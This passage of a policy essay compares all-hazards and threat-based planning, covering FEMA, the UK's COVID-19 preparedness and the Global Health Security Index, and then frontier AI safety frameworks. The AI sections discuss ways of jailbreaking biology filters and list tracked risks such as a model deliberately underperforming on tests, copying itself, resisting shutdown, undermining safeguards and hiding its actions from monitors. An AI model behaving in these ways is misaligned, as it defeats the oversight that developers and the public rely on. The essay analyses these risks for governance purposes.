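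The order called for a National Risk Register that would quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and inform federal budgets. It described the government's lists of functions as "overlapping and overbroad," named six of them, and directed the homeland security secretary to propose changes within a year. It also shifted more responsibility for preparedness to states, local governments and individuals.

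Planning can be both "risk-informed" and "all-hazards". The 2007 list was explicitly all-hazards, but the department still told states to consider threat, vulnerability and consequences when deciding how much of each capability they needed. A planner can also use risk estimates to choose which general functions to fund. In practice, a register of risks may replace the list of functions as the starting point. That would move federal planning toward the threat-based approach, although it would cover more threats than the Pentagon's two wars.

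The White House had 90 days to publish a resilience strategy but took about 15 months. Its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June 2026, says that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and cites the rising cost of disasters to taxpayers as evidence. That is weak evidence against all-hazards planning, though it is a reason to worry about who pays, because costs also rise when people build more houses on a coast or when storms get worse. The risk register was due by November 2025, but the strategy still treated implementing it as a future step.

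The strategy also calls for decisions based on realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This would keep budgets from following whichever frightening scenario is popular that year. It would also make it harder to prepare for events that have never happened, including most of the severe AI risks that developers list, because there is no record from which to calculate their odds. Read literally, the order's phrase "natural and malign risks" does not obviously cover accidents, such as an AI system damaging a power grid without anyone intending it.

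Much of what the strategy calls for is still general capacity, such as early warning, reliable communications, agreements between states to help one another, and factories that can increase production in an emergency. It also warns against preparing only for a repeat of the latest disaster.

Other parts of the government took a different position. The FEMA Review Council, which Trump set up to examine the agency, approved its final report on May 7, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The council repeated that FEMA's mission was to protect the country from "all hazards", and the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly* noted this with approval. The council also recommended encouraging the use of national capability standards and setting standards for catastrophe plans and exercises, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council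 Releases Report* (2026). These recommendations would keep much of the system that began in 2003.

In late September, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, narrowed the agency's definition of emergency management to strategically coordinating emergency services to protect "life, property, and continuity of operations". Gardner (2026) reports in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* that the definition took effect immediately. It names no hazards, so it fits a cyberattack as well as an earthquake. But it emphasizes emergency services and doesn't mention housing people after a disaster, one of the jobs that went badly after Katrina.

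## 2008 to 2026: The pandemic tests both approaches

The COVID-19 pandemic tested both approaches. British officials had spent years preparing for one named threat, an influenza pandemic. Researchers had scored 195 countries on how well they could handle an outbreak of any disease. In October 2019 they ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, but both countries did badly in the pandemic.

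### The UK's influenza scenario

The UK government keeps a classified assessment of the gravest risks to the country, and since 2008 it has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, traces how officials used these assessments. From 2005 until just before the Covid-19 pandemic, the assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. In 2018, a briefing note for the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 percent a year, because there had been three in the 20th century. It put deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000.

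A reasonable worst case is a point scenario, chosen to be severe but plausible. The 2019 assessment had only two for human infectious disease:

| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Assumed response | None | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

Officials based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Their expert advisers had said that an outbreak of that kind was likely, but that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. Officials then planned as if any outbreak of a new disease other than influenza would stay small.

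Some of the gap between 820,000 deaths and 200 comes from the different assumptions about countermeasures in the last row of the table. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect was hard to predict, yet assumed they would work against the other disease. Nobody examined a new disease that got past the contact tracers and spread across the country. There may have been a precedent, because a coronavirus may have caused the pandemic known as the Russian flu, which killed about 132,000 people in the UK from 1889 to 1894.

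### A plan to cope with the deaths

The UK's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Its authors assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those people would die. For a population of 67 million, that gives

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

They thought containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so they aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. The government would rely on voluntary advice and encourage healthy people to carry on as normal. The strategy included nothing about suppression, which means restricting contact enough to reduce the number of infections.

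Officials believed that the strategy would also work for other respiratory diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". In 2020 the government virtually abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve.

The planners' worst case was more than three times the roughly 225,000 deaths that the UK had recorded by June 2023, although the toll would probably have been higher without lockdowns and vaccines. Their mistake was to assume, within that scenario, that nobody could stop the spread. Hancock told the inquiry that this was a significantly bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months and had a reason to blame the doctrine he inherited,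 but his argument is sound. A flu plan that included ways to slow infection would have been much more useful against COVID-19 than one for managing hospitals and mortuaries.

Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but he considered them sensible to have a plan for when everything else failed.

An AI developer could make a similar mistake by correctly listing cyberattacks as a threat but assuming that a person will always direct them.

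### Testing, tracing and the exercises

The country also lacked the means to do much else. Public Health England, which was responsible for developing tests for new diseases, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases and never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, the health service set up a program for dangerous infectious diseases, but its four new treatment centers for airborne diseases had eight beds in total.

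In February 2016, officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in an exercise called Alice. The imaginary outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts, or 13 contacts per case. At that ratio, tracers in an epidemic with 5,000 new cases a day would have to find 65,000 people daily. Participants listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on how South Korea had dealt with MERS, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It completed some in part, but not the South Korean briefing or the work on quarantine.

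That October, a larger exercise called Cygnus tested the UK's response to a severe influenza pandemic, the threat officials had been planning for. More than 950 people took part over three days and concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, so participants could not practice stopping the virus early. Ministers set up a board to fix the problems, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting was on January 23, 2020. As with Hurricane Katrina, officials had rehearsed a listed threat and then failed to finish the work the rehearsal had shown was necessary.

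South Korea had done more in response to a named threat. When a traveler brought MERS into the country in 2015, officials quarantined about 17,000 people. They later added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly. In January 2020 they used these to find and isolate people with COVID-19. Preparing for a closely related virus had given them an advantage, which is a point in favor of threat-based planning. But laboratories and isolation beds are also useful against many other diseases.

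### How much the UK could have foreseen

Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the UK's risk assessments, told the inquiry that planners could not reasonably prepare for everything and that her office lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. The office used risk assessments to identify capabilities that officials could adapt during an emergency. This is close to Davis's capabilities-based planning, but he wanted planners to vary the scenarios before choosing the capabilities. Planners who use only one influenza scenario, in which nobody tries to stop the virus, will not identify a need for contact tracers.

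Two expert witnesses on infectious disease also thought it unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown pathogen on this scale. Hallett agreed, and accepted that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk. But she rejected the claim that COVID-19 was unforeseeable, because SARS and MERS had shown that coronaviruses could be dangerous. She thought a testing and tracing system that could expand in an emergency would plainly have been worth the significant cost.

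A rough calculation supports her. The pandemic will cost the UK government an estimated £376 billion or more in spending. If an equally expensive pandemic has a 3 percent chance of happening each year, the expected cost is about £11 billion a year. A standing system that reduced that cost by 5 percent would be worth about £560 million a year, not counting lives saved. The weak point in this calculation is the 3 percent figure, which officials calculated from influenza pandemics of very different severity.

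Hallett recommended planning in both directions. Officials should identify a risk and build the capabilities to deal with it, then recalculate the risk based on the capabilities the country actually has. A pandemic is a smaller risk to a country that can already test, trace and isolate people on a large scale. Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the inquiry that his department had relied too heavily on plans and now thought more about flexible capabilities. That is a reasonable change, but Cygnus showed that the UK had also lacked the capacity to carry out the plan it had.

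### Scoring every country's preparedness

The 2019 Global Health Security Index seemed to offer a more general measure. Its researchers used public sources to assess each country in six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider risk environment. The United States scored highest, with 83.5 out of 100, followed by the UK with 77.9, and Equatorial Guinea scored lowest, with 16.2 (Goldschmidt, 2022, *The Global Health Security Index*). A *Time* article described the United States and the UK as among the world's biggest failures by June 2020.

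Early studies suggested that the index was a misleading guide to how countries would fare. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* started from the hypothesis that countries with high scores would detect their first case sooner and have fewer deaths per million people. Instead, scores and deaths had a correlation of +0.31, on a scale from −1 (deaths fall in perfect step as scores rise) to +1 (deaths rise in perfect step with scores). Deaths therefore tended to be slightly higher in the countries that looked better prepared.

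These comparisons were seriously flawed because well-prepared countries are better at counting deaths and tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one tests widely and records 900 of the deaths, while the other records 300. The first country appears to have three times the death rate. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that the surprising result came largely from oversimplified analysis, misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

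In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023), Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues tried to avoid both flaws by using excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number a country would normally expect, and adjusting them for age. According to a summary by NTI, a nonprofit that helped create the index, the pandemic was clearly less deadly in countries that ranked high.

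A follow-up study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma et al., 2024), shows how much each adjustment matters. It compares countries 300 days after each one's first reported case and controls for pre-pandemic income. A ratio below 1 means countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

| Measure of COVID-19 deaths | Death rate ratio for each 10% rise in the index | Uncertainty range |
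|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Adjusted for undercounting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Adjusted for undercounting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both adjustments, each 10 percent increase in the index was associated with a death rate about 10 percent lower, though the uncertainty range for the ratio of death rates just reaches 1.00, which would mean no difference. At 100 days, the same increase was associated with a death rate about 16 percent lower, so preparation may have helped most at the start.

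The results also changed over time. Across 20 European countries, Goldschmidt found that the correlation between index scores and reported death rates was +0.52 in mid-2020, absent at the end of that year, and −0.71 by the end of 2021. Bulgaria, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. But income per person predicted excess deaths slightly better than the index, with a correlation of −0.71 against −0.69. The index may therefore have largely measured wealth, although Ledesma et al. still found a modest relationship after allowing for income.

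*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, however, found no association between a country's index score and either its infection rate or the share of infected people who died. It examined 177 countries up to September 2021 and standardized the data to make them more comparable. On balance, the early claim that preparation made things worse was wrong, but the evidence for a benefit is weaker than NTI's summary suggests.

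### What the scores left out

The study of 177 countries did find that infection rates were lower where people trusted the government and one another. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country might have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 percent, and doing the same for trust between people might have reduced them by about 40 percent. A government cannot buy trust the way it buys laboratory equipment, yet even an agency able to trace every contact needs people to answer the phone and stay at home.

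Political decisions are even harder to score. Goldschmidt argued that a valid index would have to forecast what governments will and won't do, which he considered hopeless. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023) note in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly* that the United States had more preparedness capacities than any other country but still had more than a million COVID-19 deaths. According to Medical Xpress (2021), an international group led by Fran Baum identified ten reasons why the index had failed to predict how countries would respond, including its neglect of political, economic and social conditions.

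The index also predicted outcomes poorly for islands. PHCC, a public health group in New Zealand, reports in a briefing that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality elsewhere but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands. Several islands kept the virus out by controlling their borders, which the index did not measure well.

Coordination can fail even when the supplies exist. Wormald told the UK inquiry that the country never ran out of protective equipment nationally, but some places ran short and staff had to use the wrong kind. Hancock said it had been difficult to get equipment out of the stockpiles quickly. An assessor who counted masks in the warehouse would have rated the UK well and missed these local shortages.

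Hallett thought anyone reassured by the UK's high ranking should have asked, "prepared for what?" In 2019, the only answer would have been that the UK was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy.

### The UK's new capability assessments

In its July 2025 Resilience Action Plan, which drew on Hallett's findings, the UK government admitted that it should have been better prepared. Officials still plan for every risk in the classified national assessment, but they now also assess what the government can do in response.

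The second exercise is the National Capabilities Assessment, described in the Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The 2026 round covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, the government set up a dedicated team to red-team the assessment, or challenge it as a determined critic would. The Government Office for Science supported the work.

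Officials are also assessing the local partnerships of emergency services, councils and health agencies that would carry out much of any response. They started with evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination, and later added other areas, including cyber incidents, telecommunications, water supply and excess deaths. Officials have already found gaps between local and national planning. The assessments can reveal capabilities that exist only in national documents, which is especially useful because only 8 of 42 local partnerships took part in Cygnus.

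The national assessment still has a weakness similar to one Hallett criticized. Officials judge the 23 capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, so a wrong assumption in a scenario can again produce a falsely reassuring result. The Cabinet Office says pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, instead of relying on influenza. It is also reviewing its method so that planners consider more than one scenario for each risk, but will not start changing it until 2027.

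Outsiders cannot check the results either, because the national assessment is internal. The government has promised independent panels to examine its preparations for the largest emergencies, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. It has kept the system in which one department leads on each risk. Hallett wanted to abolish that system for emergencies that affect the whole country, but the government says it has strengthened the Cabinet Office's role in those emergencies.

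The government has also held Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history. It had three main days and involved national departments, the devolved governments and local partnerships. The report on the exercise is due in winter 2026. What happened to the 12 actions from Exercise Alice is a reason to check first whether each recommendation in the report has a named owner and a deadline.

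## 2023 to 2026: AI labs build frameworks around listed threats

Like the UK's pandemic planners, AI developers had to plan for something that had not happened yet. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when language models were little more than chat programs. That same month, METR proposed that AI developers in general adopt such policies, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Anthropic (2026) later described the problem its policy faced as how to deal with risks that do not exist when a company writes its policy but could emerge quickly.

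### The if-then commitment

In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky explained the if-then commitments behind these policies. If the protections for a dangerous ability are not ready, the developer delays releasing the model or even developing it. In one of his examples, the ability is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is that ordinary users cannot easily get that help. People who disagree about whether AI will ever be that capable can still agree on what a company should do if it is. A company can also more easily accept an expensive measure that it may never have to pay for.

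Anthropic organized the commitments in its policy into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. Its staff described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above, which cover more dangerous models, largely undefined because they could not yet tell what such models would need.

Anthropic hoped the thresholds would force its staff to finish safeguards before a launch, and that competitors might copy the policy. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use this as evidence to persuade governments to act.

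### Biological weapons, step by step

Anthropic's approach to biological weapons is an example of how a lab gets from a threat model to a safeguard. Anthropic distinguishes making known weapons from inventing new ones. In its February 2026 risk report, it assumes that someone without expertise would need months to make a known weapon and would have to ask a model dozens of questions.

Anthropic uses this assumption to decide which attacks on its filters matter most. It worries chiefly about a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the filters on any question in the field without making the answers worse. A trick that works for only one afternoon, or that makes the answers worse, would probably not help a novice enough to complete a project of several months. Anthropic concedes that the assumption could be wrong, since someone might get a complete plan in one session and then work alone,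 and it is less confident in its safeguards in that case.

A catastrophe from new weapons would require a well-funded program, success in the laboratory, and then a deliberate or accidental release. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It lists the threat anyway because the damage could be enormous, defenses are hard to build, and rare catastrophes give little warning to learn from. Severity also offset low probability in the ministry's break-even example.

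The threshold for known weapons concerns models that help people with basic technical training. Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons in May 2026. It concerns models that help a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programs. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

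Testing for that is difficult. The February risk report includes these results, mostly for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model:

| Test | Result with Claude | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Creative engineering of harmless organisms | 0.603 | 0.14 for people with PhDs |
| Processing genetic data (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.732 | 0.623 for experts |
| Solving difficult puzzles in biological data | 0.615 | 0.573 for people |
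| PhD-level experts writing a protocol to rebuild a virus | 5.6 critical failures on average | 1.8 or more counts as evidence against dangerous ability |

The model beat people on the first three tests, but Anthropic still judged it to be below the threshold. The evidence that it was below came from work with human experts. In the virus trial, the experts made far more critical errors than the limit allowed. Specialists who questioned the model for two days found that it was quick to summarize research and produce ideas, but that it invented citations and was poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

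Anthropic calls the creative engineering test a weak signal because nobody knows what score would correspond to the threshold. It also admits it had not yet developed detailed threat models of what kind of AI help would matter most. This is a serious gap in a threat-based plan, where the test is supposed to measure a step on a stated path to harm. MCNAIR independently reviewed a later model and found that Anthropic's conclusion about new weapons still depended mostly on sessions with human testers.

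The threshold for known weapons has been hard to apply for a different reason. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory with a model's help. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

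Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having determined whether its models met the threshold. In February 2026 it still said only that they might. By September it had concluded that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons.

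### The filter and its gaps

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier is triggered, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, handles the request instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). At launch, the company deliberately set the classifiers to catch almost every biology question, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. An update in August cut the number of switches to Opus 5 by about 85 percent.

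Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the filter, so professional biologists could not use the model for much of their work without special access. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty of separating harmful from legitimate work with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that reliably stops someone from making a poison may also stop scientists from developing a drug this way.

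In its February report, Anthropic tested the safeguards against several variations of the threat. An attacker might find a private jailbreak or buy one on the black market, abuse a trusted customer's access, steal the model's weights, or ask only innocent-looking questions. This resembles Davis's advice to vary the assumptions of a scenario, although Anthropic varied the method of attack more than the type of attacker.

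Anthropic had earlier estimated that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or roughly 37 to 73 days a year. The danger depends on how those days are spread out. A novice with a two-month project could do much more with two unbroken months of access than with 60 scattered days. Anthropic knew of no effective public jailbreak in the six months or more before the report, but it took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones its testers found privately.

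This analysis missed a simpler failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers were not running on these chats for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. The February report, written about nine months into that period, describes a periodic inventory of deployed models as one way to check that the safeguards were still in place. Contractors are probably not the people in the threat model, so the added danger may have been small. But as in the Hurricane Pam exercise, the right threat had been identified and the work of preparing for it was still incomplete.

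### How a threat gets onto OpenAI's list

OpenAI has given the clearest public rules for choosing threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, which the company has since decided to rewrite, reserves its closest tracking for risks that meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the model to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
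- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

Three "Tracked Categories" met these criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards for the Critical level, and it promises to halt further development of any model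 that reaches that level until it has specified them.

Five other abilities are "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies because they might become dangerous or undermine other safeguards:

- working for a long time without human direction
- deliberately underperforming on tests
- copying itself, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards
- helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons

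Which list a risk is on depends on more than its severity. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list partly because building them requires rare materials and equipment, and partly because much of the knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the risk. Requiring risks to be measurable keeps the framework testable but excludes dangers that nobody has learned to test for.

The crisis scenario from Mengesha and colleagues involves self-copying, an ability on the research list. OpenAI's "potential response" is to move self-copying to the tracked list. This would add thresholds and safeguards, but it would not help a government respond after a model escapes.

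OpenAI removed persuasion, one of the original categories, from the framework. It said the risk did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It continued to ban the use of its products for political manipulation, investigate influence campaigns and support state laws on labeling AI content.

This is partly logical, because researchers, journalists and election officials can often notice a propaganda campaign while it is under way and respond, which they could not do with a harm that is complete in an hour. A risk that fails the last criterion is therefore a good candidate for general response capacity. But taking the risk off the list does not create that capacity, and OpenAI's criteria do not require checking whether anyone outside the company has it.

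### A second list, written for the law

Persuasion returned in May 2026 under another name. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and OpenAI uses it alongside the Preparedness Framework. The two lists differ considerably:

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
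| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Listed, with no levels set |
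| Loss of control | Partly in the research categories | Three levels, mostly exploratory |

OpenAI copied much of the language for its highest cyber and biological levels from the older framework. The additions are less developed. At the top level for loss of control, a model outperforms leading experts at most complex projects and can hide what it is doing from the people monitoring it. OpenAI says these levels may change substantially, except those for self-improvement.

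OpenAI says that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand. A law that adds a threat to a company's list cannot also supply a good test for it. OpenAI has no capability threshold to apply to manipulation, so it has turned to detection and response.

The newer framework also describes a response plan for many kinds of incident. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide how severe the incident is and notify the right teams, who contain it, look for the root cause and check whether they must report it to an authority. As in FEMA's planning, these response capabilities are organized by function instead of by threat. The public description does not show how much capacity the lab has to carry out the plan, such as how quickly the team can shut down a model or how often it practices.

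Google DeepMind and Meta also built their frameworks around listed threats. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to a list that included weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI had dropped persuasion five months earlier. Google DeepMind also expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control. Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta began with the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked out scenarios that could lead to them. It would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled someone to carry out one of these scenarios, and would hold back the release of a model that gave significant help but was not enough on its own. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its own five criteria.

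### Anthropic rewrites its promises

Anthropic still promised in the May 2025 version of its safety policy not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, in a rewrite led by Karnofsky, who had done much to popularize if-then commitments.

Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest levels alone. A RAND study describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, as "currently not possible."

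Karnofsky's original conditional also gave the company's staff an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing it would mean an expensive pause. This incentive matters most when test results are ambiguous, as they were in biology.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones. For more dangerous models, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to do so alone. Anthropic would delay a model if the company had a clear lead over competitors, or if all of them had strong safeguards that it had not yet matched.

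Anthropic no longer specifies fixed safeguards for future levels because it found such lists too rigid. An argument that safeguards are adequate can take account of a new kind of attack or a better defense. However, outsiders can easily check whether a company has installed a required control, while experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback and would like outside bodies, ideally regulators, to judge the arguments.

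The company must now publish a risk report every three to six months on its released models and on some that it uses only internally. It has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy requires outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for it.

In a separate roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals and grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal system that finds weaknesses in the company's biological filters as effectively as all its outside bounty hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early.

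In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought it better for a company to admit that it will not pause than to leave in place a promise it would not honor, and they noted that earlier versions already had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without becoming more open, and that Anthropic was largely judging its own work. The blogger thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company had broken promises people had relied on in important decisions.

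Anthropic also changed the list, adding sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and removing radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to cyberattacks. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy for the removals and guessed that Anthropic now thinks these risks are unlikely to be catastrophic. Its September system card shows that the company kept testing and filtering its models for cyber misuse. A risk can therefore receive a lot of attention without being on the list, but the policy has no cyber threshold that outsiders could use to judge that work.

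Four smaller revisions followed by July, and Anthropic (2026) still showed version 3.4 as the newest on December 2.

### A promise to help governments respond

At the threshold for new biological weapons, Anthropic promises to go beyond better filters by identifying the most worrying specific paths to such a weapon, writing recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and sharing these with policymakers. OpenAI similarly says that at its Critical biological threshold it would contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

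These are among the few places where the labs connect a model capability with a response capability outside the company. A developer that has tested a model closely may know which attack the model makes easier, and a health ministry could use this to decide what its laboratories look for.

The timing is a problem because Anthropic's promise to share advice takes effect only when a model reaches the threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model had not reached it. South Korea had years between MERS and COVID-19 to build laboratories and isolation beds, but a ministry that first receives advice when a dangerous model already exists may have only months. Anthropic could share the advice sooner, and much of what a ministry would need, such as disease surveillance and testing that can expand quickly, would also help against natural outbreaks.

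### The case for a list

A list of threats gives engineers something to build and test. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters because its first policy required them for models that might help with weapons. A general instruction to be careful would probably not have created the same pressure. A short list also keeps costs down. The biological filter alone needed training data, outside experts, a bounty program and repeated revision, and it still blocked many harmless questions.

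Specific promises also make it possible to tell when a company breaks them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found several lapses, which it lists on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company thought the risk from these lapses was minimal, but no one could have identified them without a deadline and a stated method.

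This advantage depends heavily on how a threshold is worded. Anthropic, for example, added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged the two in February 2026, and revised the definition in April and July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

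Doubling means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At double speed, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). People can still disagree about what the normal rate would have been and how much of the change AI caused.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that days later Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models.

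This disagreement is partly a success for the method, because METR had a stated standard it could use to challenge the company. People could argue about the Pentagon's two-war standard for the same reason. But the threshold has had five definitions in less than two years, so anyone asking whether Anthropic crossed it has to specify which definition they mean.

### Different thresholds at different companies

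Even where companies list the same threat, they do not necessarily act at the same point:

| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Meaningful help for novices beyond the tools of 2021 |
| New biological weapons | Replaces a rare specialist on a well-funded team | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people |
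| Faster AI research | Progress doubles, or AI can replace all researchers | Critical: a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, or AI becomes a superhuman researcher |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical thresholds |

If automation tripled the speed of AI research at both companies, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, while OpenAI would not yet have met its fivefold test for Critical. OpenAI might already have reached its High threshold, which requires stronger security but no halt. So if a minister hears that two companies have "crossed the AI research threshold", the companies could be in quite different situations.

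Competition can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if it confirms that another company has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the reduction publicly, stay more protective than that competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are sensible for one company, but if several adopted them, the developer with the weakest safeguards would influence everyone else's. Anthropic cited this problem when it gave up its own promise.

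### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have improved a great deal by copying one another.

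Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, to specify the model capability at which they would pause development, and to search systematically for unknown risks. The ratings predate the third version of Anthropic's framework, which moved further from a fixed commitment to pause.

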